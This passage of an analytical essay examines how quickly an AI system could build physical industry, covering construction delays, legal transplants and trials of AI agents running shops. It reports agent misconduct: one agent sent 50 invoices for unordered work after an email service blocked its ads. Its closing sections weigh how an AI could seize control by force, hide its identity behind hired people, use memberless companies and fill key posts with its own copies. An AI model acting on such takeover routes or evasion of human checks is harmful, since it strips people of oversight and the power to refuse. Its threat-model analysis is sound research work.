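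Tesla also built a plant near Berlin, where the rules were different. It started clearing the site in early 2020 and hoped to make cars there from July 2021. The state of Brandenburg let it build on provisional permits, at its own risk, but gave final approval only in March 2022. Tesla caused part of this delay by adding a battery plant to its application, which required another round of public consultation. The pandemic may also have slowed the work, but by the end Tesla was waiting for the permit, and it opened the factory less than three weeks after getting it.

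According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, Elon Musk's AI company built the Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days after being told it would take 24 months, then doubled it to 200,000 processors in another 92 days.

xAI's 122-day count for Colossus began with an existing building, a closed Electrolux appliance factory. The newsletter *The Factory That Changed Everything* dates the purchase of the site to December 2023, about five months before the count starts. The site's grid connection could supply only 8 megawatts (MW) of the 150 MW the project needed. xAI built a substation itself, but the grid did not supply the full 150 MW until 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*.

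xAI ran as many as 35 gas turbines at its Colossus site in South Memphis without an air-quality permit. Inside Climate News' *In South Memphis, Elon Musk’s Colossus Operated Gas Turbines Without Appropriate Permits* reports that xAI applied for a permit in January 2025 and got it in July, over a year after the turbines started. The company had claimed a waiver for the first 364 days, but lawyers for an environmental group said that no such waiver existed for turbines of this size. Most builders wouldn't accept the risks of leaving a permit until after the work.

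Still, some of the speed came from good management. Tom's Hardware reports that xAI needed only 19 days to get the first processors running. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that the company had 200 MW ready at its next Memphis site in six months, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis found comparable clusters took other companies about 15 months. The research group Epoch AI, which follows construction through satellite images and permits, reports in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that large American data centres take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) of power. Companies in the same country with access to much the same equipment therefore differ by a factor of two or three in how fast they build.

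### Delays set by physics

Some steps take a fixed time for physical reasons. Engineers usually rate concrete by its strength after 28 days, although special mixes let crews put weight on it sooner. Workers have to warm a new coke oven over several weeks, or its brick lining cracks. Transformer makers dry the paper insulation under vacuum before filling the tank with oil. A finished transformer can weigh 400 tonnes, so it travels slowly and only on certain routes.

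These limits explain only a small share of the years in the table. Even for nuclear reactors, where testing matters most, the time it takes varies widely. Operators bring a new reactor up to full power in steps and check it at each one. Vogtle 3 took about nine months from fuel loading to commercial operation, while Zhangzhou 1 took less than three. Physics probably sets a minimum construction time of weeks for a data centre and a year or two for a large power station, though nobody has had much reason to find out exactly.

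Deep mines have a longer minimum construction time. The Resolution copper deposit in Arizona is a kilometre underground, and Manalo expects construction there to take longer than at a typical mine. The company discovered the deposit about 30 years ago and still hasn't started building the mine.

### Delays set by suppliers

The wait for gas turbines is the clearest case of a supplier's queue. GE Vernova, the largest maker, had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and expected to be producing 20 GW a year that summer, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). At that rate, clearing the backlog would take almost six years. The company plans to raise output to 24 GW a year in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, which would shorten that to a little over four and a half years. Consistent with this, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) reports that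 GE Vernova is now scheduling deliveries for 2031. Siemens Energy was already filling orders for 2030 and 2031 in April 2026, according to *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (Argus, 2026).

Of the 116 GW in GE Vernova's queue, 63 GW are reservations that customers have not yet turned into orders. Some customers will drop out, and others may have reserved places with several makers. The actual wait could therefore be shorter than the official one, particularly if the data-centre boom cools.

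### Delays set by law and public consent

The IEA found that permits remain the main cause of delay for transmission lines, especially in rich countries, according to NS Energy's *Bottlenecks threaten power grid upgrades*. SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, is an extreme example. Its developers proposed it in 2006 and started building in 2023, when they expected construction to take about three years.

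Permits are also the main reason why mines due to open from 2026 onward are late, according to Manalo. Native American tribes consider the Resolution site sacred, and federal agencies have at times withdrawn or paused approvals. A court allowed the company to take over the land in March 2026, but the company still needs state permits, and production may not start until the mid-2030s. In Ecuador, the government revoked the environmental licence of the Loma Larga gold project in October 2025, four months after issuing it, because farmers, Indigenous groups and local authorities feared for their water. Better engineering could have prevented this only if it had removed the risk to the water and people had believed that it had.

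Approval can also stop for a whole industry at once. On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main grid, and barred any from moving forward until the audit was finished. The grid's operator, ERCOT, was considering requests for 474 GW, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and about 90 percent of the requested power was for data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026).

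The order was narrower than some headlines suggested. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says it was not a moratorium. ERCOT expected the audit to take less than nine months, and at first kept its April 2027 deadline for the grid study that large projects need. The state's environmental agency, which Abbott had also told to withhold approvals, later resumed work on permits. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

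KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95 percent of projects had answered ERCOT's survey of more than 250 questions by early December, and that ERCOT expected to finish the audit on 10 December. But Gina Hinojosa, who won the election to succeed Abbott, has promised a moratorium when she takes office in January.

An AI system could have answered the 250 questions in minutes, but it would then have had to wait for everyone else's answers, the regulators' meeting and a new governor's decision. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the order might not cover projects outside ERCOT's area or those that generate all their own power. Many of the projects that generate their own power, however, would need gas turbines.

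### What a very capable planner could shorten

Planning and paperwork are the easiest parts for an AI system to speed up. It could compare thousands of sites and choose places whose governments want the project, as Shanghai's did. It could also buy sites that already have buildings, permits or power, though the supply of such sites is limited.

Officials would still decide how long permits take, as they do for chip fabs, but they can move fast in an emergency. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany passed a law that cut back environmental reviews for terminals to import liquefied gas. It opened the first, at Wilhelmshaven, in December 2022, about seven months after construction began. Germany hired the most complicated piece of equipment, a specialised ship, so the project didn't have to wait in a supplier's queue either.

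Construction and commissioning could probably go about twice as fast in many cases, judging by how much faster xAI builds than its competitors. A planner could schedule every crew and delivery, run three shifts, move work into factories and find faults in simulation before construction starts. Large numbers of robots might speed up the work further.

Suppose the planner cuts permits and finance for the gas power station from 18 months to 6, foundations from 15 to 8, installation from 9 to 5 and commissioning from 6 to 3. The station would still take 60 + 5 + 3 = 68 months instead of 75, because the turbine would still take 60 months to arrive. If the planner could redesign the station around smaller engines that arrive within a year, it would take 6 + 8 + 5 + 3 = 22 months. Avoiding the scarce part therefore saves far more time than speeding up everything else. xAI did this in Memphis with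 small rented turbines, which burn more fuel and pollute more.

A single developer can often avoid a queue this way, but if every developer switched to small turbines, those would soon have a waiting list too. Outbidding other buyers would only change who waits, as with ASML's machines. The IEA attributes the doubling of waits for transformers and cables since 2021 partly to many regions expanding their grids at once. For turbines, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put orders at 110 GW in late 2025, when factories could make only 60 to 70 GW a year, according to Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*. If orders continued at that rate and output didn't rise, each year of orders would add about eight months to the wait.

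The strength of this objection depends on how quickly suppliers can expand. Turbine makers are adding capacity cautiously, partly because an earlier American boom in gas power collapsed in the early 2000s and left them with too many factories. An AI system or government that guaranteed to buy turbines for 20 years might persuade them to expand much faster, and better engineering might get more turbines from existing factories. The new factories would need castings, machine tools and transformers from other companies that also have queues, so the first round of expansion would be the slowest. Once suppliers' output grew as fast as demand, the waits would stop getting longer, though they wouldn't disappear.

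## Moving laws and political institutions between societies

A company that reserves a gas turbine usually pays part of the price years before the machine arrives. It takes that risk because it expects a court to make the manufacturer deliver or return the money, and it knows the manufacturer expects the same. Industry also depends on secure property rights, because few investors would build a plant that takes ten years to pay for itself if they thought someone might confiscate it in the third. Shared standards let a builder order bolts from a stranger and know that they will fit. Credit depends on these other institutions, since banks lend most readily against property they could seize.

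In *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), the economic historian Douglass North cites his estimate with John Wallis that transaction costs made up 45 percent of American national product in 1970. They counted the cost of specifying what people exchange and enforcing their agreements, which includes much of the work of banks, insurers, lawyers and managers.

### Why a code is not a legal system

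North divides institutions into formal rules, informal norms, and the way people enforce both. Only the formal rules are text, which another society can easily copy. Greif and Kingston (2011) argue in *Institutions* that even a formal rule works mainly because people expect each other to follow it. Americans drive on the right because they expect other drivers to do so and don't want to crash. A law telling women to drive on the right and men on the left would fail, even if it were clearly written.

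Expectations can change quickly if everyone changes them together. At five in the morning on 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right. The government had spent years preparing, so each driver knew that the others knew about the change.

Courts depend on a longer chain of expectations. A factory owner pays her supplier because she expects a court to make her pay if he sues. She expects this because judges usually follow the law and bailiffs usually carry out their orders, and the bailiffs do so partly because they expect to lose their jobs if they take bribes. If enough people come to expect bribery, paying a bribe becomes sensible, and the courts stop working even though the law hasn't changed.

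The need for shared expectations is a different obstacle from tacit knowledge. Someone who has read enough memoirs, court reports and gossip might know exactly how Swiss courts work, including the unwritten parts, and still be unable to set one up elsewhere, because the people there must share the expectations it depends on.

### Countries that copied their laws

Most countries took their legal codes from a few European countries. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, studied 49 countries outside the socialist bloc. They classed ten, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, as origins, which developed their legal order largely by themselves. The other 39 were transplants. A transplant counted as receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or if its people already knew the law's basic principles,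 as British settlers in Australia did. Eleven of the 39 were receptive.

Colombia was one of those that failed. It copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost unchanged, but dropped the requirement, still common in Europe, that new corporations get state approval. At the end of the century it revised the code on a Chilean model and made approval compulsory, after most other countries had relaxed the rule. The legislative records contain no explanation for either change, and Berkowitz and colleagues suspect that nobody had considered what the laws meant.

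Berkowitz and colleagues then compared how well the laws worked, using an index of "legality" that combines ratings from 1980 to 1995 of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks of expropriation and broken contracts. The groups had similar laws on paper, with no significant difference in 19 of 22 comparisons of how well statutes protected shareholders and creditors. But unreceptive transplants scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on legality, while receptive ones did about as well as the origins. The estimates imply that being unreceptive also reduced income per person by a factor of about 2.7, entirely by lowering legality. Colombia's income per person was $1,400 in 1994, and they estimate it would have been about $3,785 had the country been receptive.

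The Colombian figure deserves little weight. Berkowitz and colleagues controlled for membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, but only four of the 28 unreceptive transplants belonged to it, while 18 of the other 21 countries did. With so little overlap, it is hard to separate the effect of the transplant from other differences between rich and poor countries. Settlers also brought skills and often savings to Australia, along with familiarity with English law. The finding that countries with similar statutes had very different courts is more secure.

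In 2001 Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson used the death rates of early European settlers to try to isolate the effect of institutions on income. They argued that colonisers set up regimes to extract wealth where settlers died in large numbers, and built institutions that protected property where settlers survived. Former colonies with lower death rates had better institutions and much higher incomes. David Albouy objected in 2012 that 36 of the 64 countries had death rates borrowed from other countries, and that the data mixed soldiers on campaign with labourers and bishops. He found that correcting for this made the estimates unreliable. Acemoglu and colleagues replied that the result holds when they limit the influence of the most extreme death rates. The estimates are too fragile to show how much institutions affect income.

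### Copying the outward form

Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013), in *Looking Like a State*, describe governments that adopt the structures of a working state elsewhere, which hide the fact that they don't work themselves. They call this isomorphic mimicry. In biology, mimicry describes harmless flies that look like wasps.

Uganda's anti-corruption laws have been much stronger on paper than in practice. Around 2009 the monitoring group Global Integrity gave the laws close to full marks but rated their enforcement far lower. In 2012 Uganda's auditor general reported that about $13 million of foreign aid had disappeared from the prime minister's office.

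Donors encourage this kind of copying. According to Devpolicy's *Confronting capability traps*, aid agencies prefer to measure success by the money they spend and the reforms a government undertakes. Pritchett and colleagues add that donors often give new organisations tasks they can't yet perform, which damages their legitimacy and their chance to learn. They estimate that Haiti or Liberia would need many decades to reach India's level of administrative capability, and millennia to reach Singapore's. The estimate of millennia reflects how little progress these states have been making and isn't a forecast, since Singapore itself took far less time.

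### Transplants that took hold

Japan's new legal system worked, even though the government had a strong reason to adopt legal reforms only for show in the late nineteenth century. Treaties exempted Western residents from Japanese courts, and the Western powers would not give up this privilege until Japan had laws they recognised.

The Japanese government began reorganising the courts in the 1870s, and judges introduced Western rules case by case before there were comprehensive codes. The French jurist Gustave Boissonade led the drafting of a civil code, but the government shelved it after critics complained that it clashed with Japanese family customs. The code that took effect in 1898 drew mainly on German law and left room for local practice. John Wigmore, an American legal scholar who had taught in Tokyo, judged that the new codes were "not in conflict with existing custom". Foreigners'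 exemption from Japanese courts ended in 1899. The process took about 25 years in a country that already had experienced officials, high literacy for its time, and merchants who were used to written contracts and credit.

French armies took control of the German Rhineland in the 1790s. The French abolished its guilds and feudal obligations within a few years and introduced a civil code that made everyone equal before the law. In *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011) compared territories the French had ruled for 3 to 19 years with territories they had not ruled. They used the percentage of people living in towns of more than 5,000 as a proxy for prosperity.

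| Year | Eight territories under French rule | Five other territories west of the river Elbe |
|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| 1800 | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| 1850 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| 1900 | 43.6 | 35.6 |

The gap was slightly smaller in 1850 than in 1800, but it had tripled by 1900, as industry spread through Germany. Acemoglu and colleagues think the reforms mattered most then because guilds could no longer keep out new firms and machines. They estimate that 19 years of French rule added about 12 percentage points to a territory's urban share by 1900, but this estimate is not statistically significant on its own. The evidence for any effect after 1800 is borderline in their main test and disappears when small and large territories are weighted equally. They acknowledge that they have clearer evidence that the reforms did no harm than that they helped.

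Lecce and Ogliari (2019), in *Institutional Transplant and Cultural Proximity*, found that French reforms in Prussia did more for the economy in counties whose religion was closer to that of France. Other researchers doubt that the reforms helped at all. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, re-examined the Prussian evidence and found neither that pattern nor any gain from French rule. The French had ruled mostly in western Prussia, which was ahead of the east before they came. Acemoglu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by leaving the east out of their main comparison, though the French-ruled territories in the table were also ahead by 1800. Kopsidis and Bromley (2014) reject the idea that an imposed reform set off Germany's growth.

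After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, people in the Rhineland who had gained from the French codes fought successfully to keep them. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old rulers returned and undid most of the reforms. This fits Greif and Kingston's account of rules, since an army could impose a code on all of these places, but the code lasted where influential people wanted to keep using it.

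The most complete transplant took place in eastern Germany, which adopted the western currency in July 1990 and, with some exceptions, western law in October. Western Germany also sent officials, and about 35,000 were working in eastern administrations by the mid-1990s. Russia, which was leaving a planned economy at about the same time, imported company law but not judges to apply it. Berkowitz and colleagues note that this law was the most sophisticated in the former Soviet Union, yet managers and large owners routinely violated shareholders' rights and the courts did little about it.

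Eastern Germany soon had working courts, but its productivity did not catch up. Output per worker was well under half of the western level in 1991, roughly 70 percent by the mid-1990s and about 80 percent in the late 2010s. Part of the remaining gap has causes other than slow adoption of institutions. Converting eastern wages into western marks at one to one immediately made many factories uncompetitive, many young people left, and large companies kept their headquarters in the west. Still, if laws, money and officials were all that separated rich regions from poor ones, most of the remaining gap should have closed long ago. Some attitudes also changed slowly. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln estimated in 2007 that easterners' greater support for state intervention would take 20 to 40 years to fade.

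### Would copies of an AI need courts?

People need courts partly because they want different things and can't watch each other all the time, though small groups often manage without them. *Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms* summarises the theory that members of a small trading network can punish cheats themselves, but watching everyone takes more effort as the network grows, until a state with laws and police does it with less. Ten traders make 45 pairs who might cheat each other, and a thousand make almost 500,000. Greif and Kingston give the example of the auction site eBay, which at first relied on buyers and sellers rating each other but had to add formal rules as it grew.

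Greif's best-known historical case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean. He argues that they enforced agreements by collectively refusing to hire any agent who had cheated one of them. Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that the merchants also used courts, and Greif defended his reading. The evidence from human groups therefore strongly supports only the weaker claim that people can often trust each other without courts when they deal repeatedly and news spreads easily.

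Anything beyond that about AI is conjecture. If all copies of a system wanted the same outcome, regardless of which copy achieved it, they would have no reason to cheat or sue each other. If they could also read each other's records easily, the network could grow much larger before it needed formal enforcement. A company that ran a thousand copies might get some of this benefit by giving them all the same instructions.

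But copies don't necessarily share a goal. If one negotiates for a mine and another for a smelter, their instructions conflict, and their owners would still want a contract. Copies that learn on the job would also become less alike, and a copy would need some way to check that the one it was dealing with hadn't been altered.

Trust also doesn't protect against honest mistakes. Courts, auditors and rival firms catch errors as well as fraud, because the people involved look at things differently. If a thousand copies misread a specification in the same way, they could cooperate perfectly and still build faulty machines.

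### Owning, borrowing and buying

An AI system that deals with people has to fit their expectations. Owning a warehouse means that the land registry, the police and the neighbours treat it as yours, and the system can't make them do that just by knowing property law. The simplest solution is for the system to act for a company. A company can already own property, borrow and sue, whatever legal status AI agents have or acquire, and registering one takes days in many countries. Through the company, the system can use courts that took centuries to develop. Institutions are therefore a much smaller obstacle than chip fabs for a system that works inside the existing economy.

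The arrangement lasts only as long as people cooperate. A court can void the company's contracts, and a bank can freeze its account in an afternoon. Suppliers may also refuse to deal with the company if they believe that it won't keep its promises or that a judge would no longer enforce them.

An AI system that tried to take control by force might not lose everything that depends on people's cooperation. Conquerors have often kept an occupied country's officials and factories working. The political scientist Peter Liberman showed in the 1990s that Nazi Germany extracted a great deal from the industrial economies of occupied western Europe, where most people kept going to work. This is evidence against the idea that institutions collapse as soon as someone seizes them. We can only guess whether it applies to AI, since Germany had soldiers in the streets and the people it ruled knew what to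 expect from an occupying army.

An economy without humans would not need a land registry, but it would still have to allocate scarce equipment, such as turbines, among projects. Large companies make many such decisions internally without courts or prices, so copies of an AI system that shared a goal could perhaps do the same on a larger scale. Soviet planners could order steel moved from any factory to any other, but Soviet workers still produced less than half as much as American workers. The planners had poor information, and managers lied to them. Copies of an honest AI system might eliminate the lying, but nobody knows how much of the information problem would remain.

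## AI systems working through markets, contracts and hired people

With enough money, an AI system acting through a company could order parts, rent factories and hire people whose skills nobody has written down, so it might not need to rebuild any industry. Apple became one of the world's most valuable companies while contractors such as Foxconn assembled nearly all its phones. The Chinese laboratory that built a prototype EUV machine got much of its know-how by hiring former ASML engineers.

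To work this way, an AI system has to get and hold money, make agreements, tell people what to do, check the results, and act when somebody doesn't deliver. Since early 2025, a few companies have let AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions) try this with real money.

### The trials

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, helped run the best-known trials. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a 2025 trial in which Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic put Claude, Anthropic's language model, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and bargained with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic staff. In a second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, gave Claudius better tools and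 added machines in New York and London.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

Another start-up, Bottleneck Labs, gave its agents more freedom. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business—and Lost $447* describes how the company handed an existing phone app to an OpenAI model for a day. The company then gave seven agents, each built on a different leading model, a computer, an email address, a bank account and three days to make as much money as they could. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports the results.

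| Trial | Length | Money | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | About a month | Lost money | Restocked the shop and posed as the wholesaler |
| Project Vend, phase two | Several months | Few loss-making weeks | Approved purchases, delivered goods, undid bad deals |
| Andon Market | Five months to September 2026 | Balance fell from $100,000 to about $61,000 | Signed the lease, helped with permits, stepped in over labour law |
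| One agent with an existing app | 24 hours | Balance fell from $350 to $250.50, no new revenue | Supplied the app and the accounts |
| Seven agents starting from nothing | 72 hours | Balances fell from $2,100 to $1,740 in total, no revenue | Halted two runs and cancelled invoices |

### Earning money and keeping it

Claudius lost money in its first month, mostly because it was too obliging. Anthropic reports that a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, but it only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It gave Anthropic staff a 25 percent discount, although almost every customer worked there. For a while, it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

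Newer models and ordinary office procedure fixed much of this. Claudius could now see what each item had cost and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, which helped less. It ran on the same model as Claudius and largely shared its weaknesses, approving about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. The shop remained easy to cheat. Wall Street Journal reporters testing a machine talked it into giving away its snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

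Andon Market has not made a profit. Its balance was $61,186 after five months, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*, which summarises a report in *Time*. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts the shop's revenue at about $20,000 and the cost of running the AI at about the same. The true loss is probably bigger than the balance suggests. Luna started with $100,000 and took in about $20,000, so it can have spent only about $59,000. Five months' rent ($37,500) and the AI ($20,000) would use up nearly all of that, leaving almost nothing for stock and two full-time workers. Andon Labs presumably pays some of the bills from other funds.

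A gift shop on an expensive street is a hard way to make money, and nobody ran the same shop with a human manager for comparison.

Bottleneck Labs' agents did worse. Almost all of them left themselves idle for most of the 72 hours, one for more than 40 hours in a row. The agent built on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to audit strangers' code. When an email service blocked its advertisements, the agent sent 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work that nobody had ordered, because the payment company would deliver those. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run once it received complaints about spam.

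These results may soon be out of date. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that every model failed at Andon Labs' simulated vending business when the simulation launched in late 2024, and that one model had beaten the human benchmark by May 2025. But the simulation did not include people like the reporters who asked for a free PlayStation.

An AI system may not have to earn its money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account. A bank account must belong to a person or a company, but whoever holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend from it, so a program can control the money without a bank's approval.

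### Hiring people and making agreements

Hiring was one of the easier steps. The AI agent Luna posted job advertisements within five minutes of starting, according to The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?*, and some applicants did not realise they were talking to an AI. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna held about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each and offered jobs to about half the interviewees, two of whom joined. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, another agent found and hired a barista, according to Fortune (2026).

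AI agents can also bargain. In April 2026 Anthropic set up a marketplace in which Claude traded goods on behalf of 69 employees. The agents closed 186 deals worth about $4,000 without human help.

The AI agents were less reliable about the law. SFist (2026) reports that Luna struggled with permits and that people signed the lease. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius and its chief executive were ready to agree until a colleague mentioned that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Claudius's training text probably covered that law, but nothing prompted the model to check. Claudius also tried to recruit an employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was well below California's minimum.

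### Giving instructions and enforcing them

Luna, the AI system that runs a shop in San Francisco, keeps track of deliveries, plans shifts and watches the shop through security cameras. Felix Carson, a clerk there, told IEEE Spectrum that it's "almost like I'm running the store", according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). He sometimes ignores an instruction to check something in the back because that would leave the sales floor empty. Luna also repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asks him to remove it.

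Some of Luna's checks worked. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that when a worker left mid-shift, Luna told them to come straight back and confirmed on camera that the shop was empty.

Luna was slow to enforce its own rules. It had written a handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a formal warning. The handbook then dropped out of its working memory, and Luna repeatedly excused one worker's lateness. Andon Labs eventually told it to search for the handbook, and Luna proposed a verbal warning. A staff member replied that several conversations had already taken place and asked whether the worker was "really the right fit". Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, admits that this was a leading question. Luna recommended dismissing the worker, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, only after this exchange. People at Andon Labs reviewed the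 recommendation and carried it out, as Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

Andon Labs had to carry out the dismissal because it is the shop workers' legal employer. Luna can't employ anyone, and it couldn't sue a supplier who kept its money.

### Who is bound when software agrees

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, software acting as an "electronic agent" can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The contract binds the people or companies that use the software.

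Companies can't easily escape what their software agrees to. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In a Singapore case, trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, but the Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the contracts were valid. It looked at what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the software, because a program has no knowledge or intentions in law.

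Software has no legal personality, so it can't own property, sue or be sued. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying AI legal personality. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI from owning property or serving as a company's director. The three existing laws hardly affect an agent like Luna, because the company it acts for is the legal person.

### A company with no members

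Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that existing company law already lets software get most of the benefits of personality. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are its members:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The company's operating agreement commits it to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person transfers money to the company and resigns.

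The company then has no members, but it can still own property and make contracts, and the program decides what it does. Many states base their law on a uniform act that dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied in 2018 that Bayern misreads the statutes, which were written on the assumption that companies have members. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agreed with Bayern the same year that the method works, but considered it dangerous. He expected companies without human controllers to do best in crime, because there would be nobody to arrest. He also doubted that states would forbid them, since states compete to register companies. No court seems to have ruled on a company of this kind.

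The dispute may matter less than it seems. A company without members would still have trouble opening a bank account, because American banks must identify a person who controls a company before accepting it as a customer. An AI system could avoid the problem by finding one human owner willing to sign whatever it recommends, but that owner could change their mind, a risk that Bayern's method removes.

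### Ten times the output

If AI systems could hire people on a large scale, they might also get more out of them than human managers do. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replaced the workers. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems would advise each of them in real time and reorganise whole factories. The estimate multiplies three gains:

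- Individual workers become about 2 times as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Firms become about 3 times as productive, because top firms are about that far ahead of the mean.
- The number of manual workers doubles, as people move out of office jobs that AI has taken over.

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to about 10. Forethought describes the piece as a rough research note and is uncertain about the size of each gain.

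Multiplying the three numbers assumes that they are independent and that there are enough machines. Top firms lead partly because they hire better workers, so the first two gains overlap. The second assumption matters more. Under the Hall and Jones formula with a capital share of one third, four times as much effective labour on the same machines yields only about 2.5 times the output. Tripling firms' productivity as well would raise that to about 7.6 times. The rest of the gain would have to wait until people had built more machines.

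The threefold gain from firms is the most doubtful number. Chad Syverson found in 2004 that within a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top got about 1.9 times as much output from the same inputs as a plant near the bottom. Lifting an average plant to near the top would therefore raise its output from the same inputs by roughly 40 percent. Gaps in output per worker are bigger, around four to one, partly because leading plants have more equipment, which instructions can't supply.

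Better instructions can also fail to close the remaining gaps. David Atkin and colleagues gave Pakistani football makers a cutting pattern that wasted less material, but few firms adopted it. The firms paid their cutters by the piece, and the new pattern slowed the cutters down at first, so they had a reason to tell the owners that it was no good. More firms adopted it after the researchers paid workers a bonus for learning to use it. An AI manager could change the pay scheme, but first it would have to realise that the workers were misleading it.

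Trials of AI advice have given mixed results. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in 2023 that call-centre staff resolved 14 percent more problems an hour with AI suggestions, and the least experienced improved by about a third. This supports the idea that AI can help weaker workers catch up. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and found no gain on average. Owners who were doing well earned about 15 percent more, while the weaker ones earned about 8 percent less, perhaps because they asked for help with harder problems.

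These trials used 2023 models, and an AI system that supervised every worker all day could achieve more than occasional advice. The consultants who raised productivity in the Indian textile plants stayed only a few months. The gains could also be much larger in poor countries, where firms lag further behind. For a rich country, a total gain of two to four times seems easier to defend than tenfold. Forethought's figures for workers give a total gain of about 3.8 times if the firm gain is 1.5 instead of 3 and the machines are the same.

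### People who could refuse

An AI system that works through hired people can lose them quickly. In October 2022 the American government barred its citizens and residents from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a licence, and American equipment suppliers pulled their engineers out within days. Refusal can also bring down a government. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Millions of workers went on strike, civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank would not pay him, and he gave up after four days.

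Companies and governments have always depended on people who could refuse. The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1741 that governors have "nothing to support them but opinion". Companies and governments usually keep their power because a worker who quits alone loses a wage and somebody else takes the job. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store* reports that Carson finds working for an AI manager "nauseating" but stays because he needs the work. Most orders are also harmless on their own. Thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium for the first atomic bomb used in war without knowing what it was for.

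An employer that people would refuse to work for can hide its identity. North Korean programmers have worked for American companies under stolen identities, while paid helpers in the United States kept the company laptops in their homes. One helper in Arizona, Christina Chapman, got them jobs at more than 300 companies and brought in $17 million before the authorities caught her. A large factory is harder to disguise than a remote programmer because it needs permits, a grid connection and suppliers who will ask questions. But its staff and suppliers may not care who ultimately owns it as long as they are paid.

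A dictator needs trusted deputies, any of whom might overthrow him, while an AI system could fill those posts with copies of itself. The people who could still refuse to cooperate would mostly be manual workers, who would find it harder to coordinate. However, people might unite more readily against a machine than against a human ruler, and governments could forbid everyone to deal with it. People and governments would have little reason to do either if the system obeyed the law and paid well.

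An AI system's dependence on people limits what it can do, but only if they recognise the danger while it still needs many of them, and it will need fewer as robots take over physical work.

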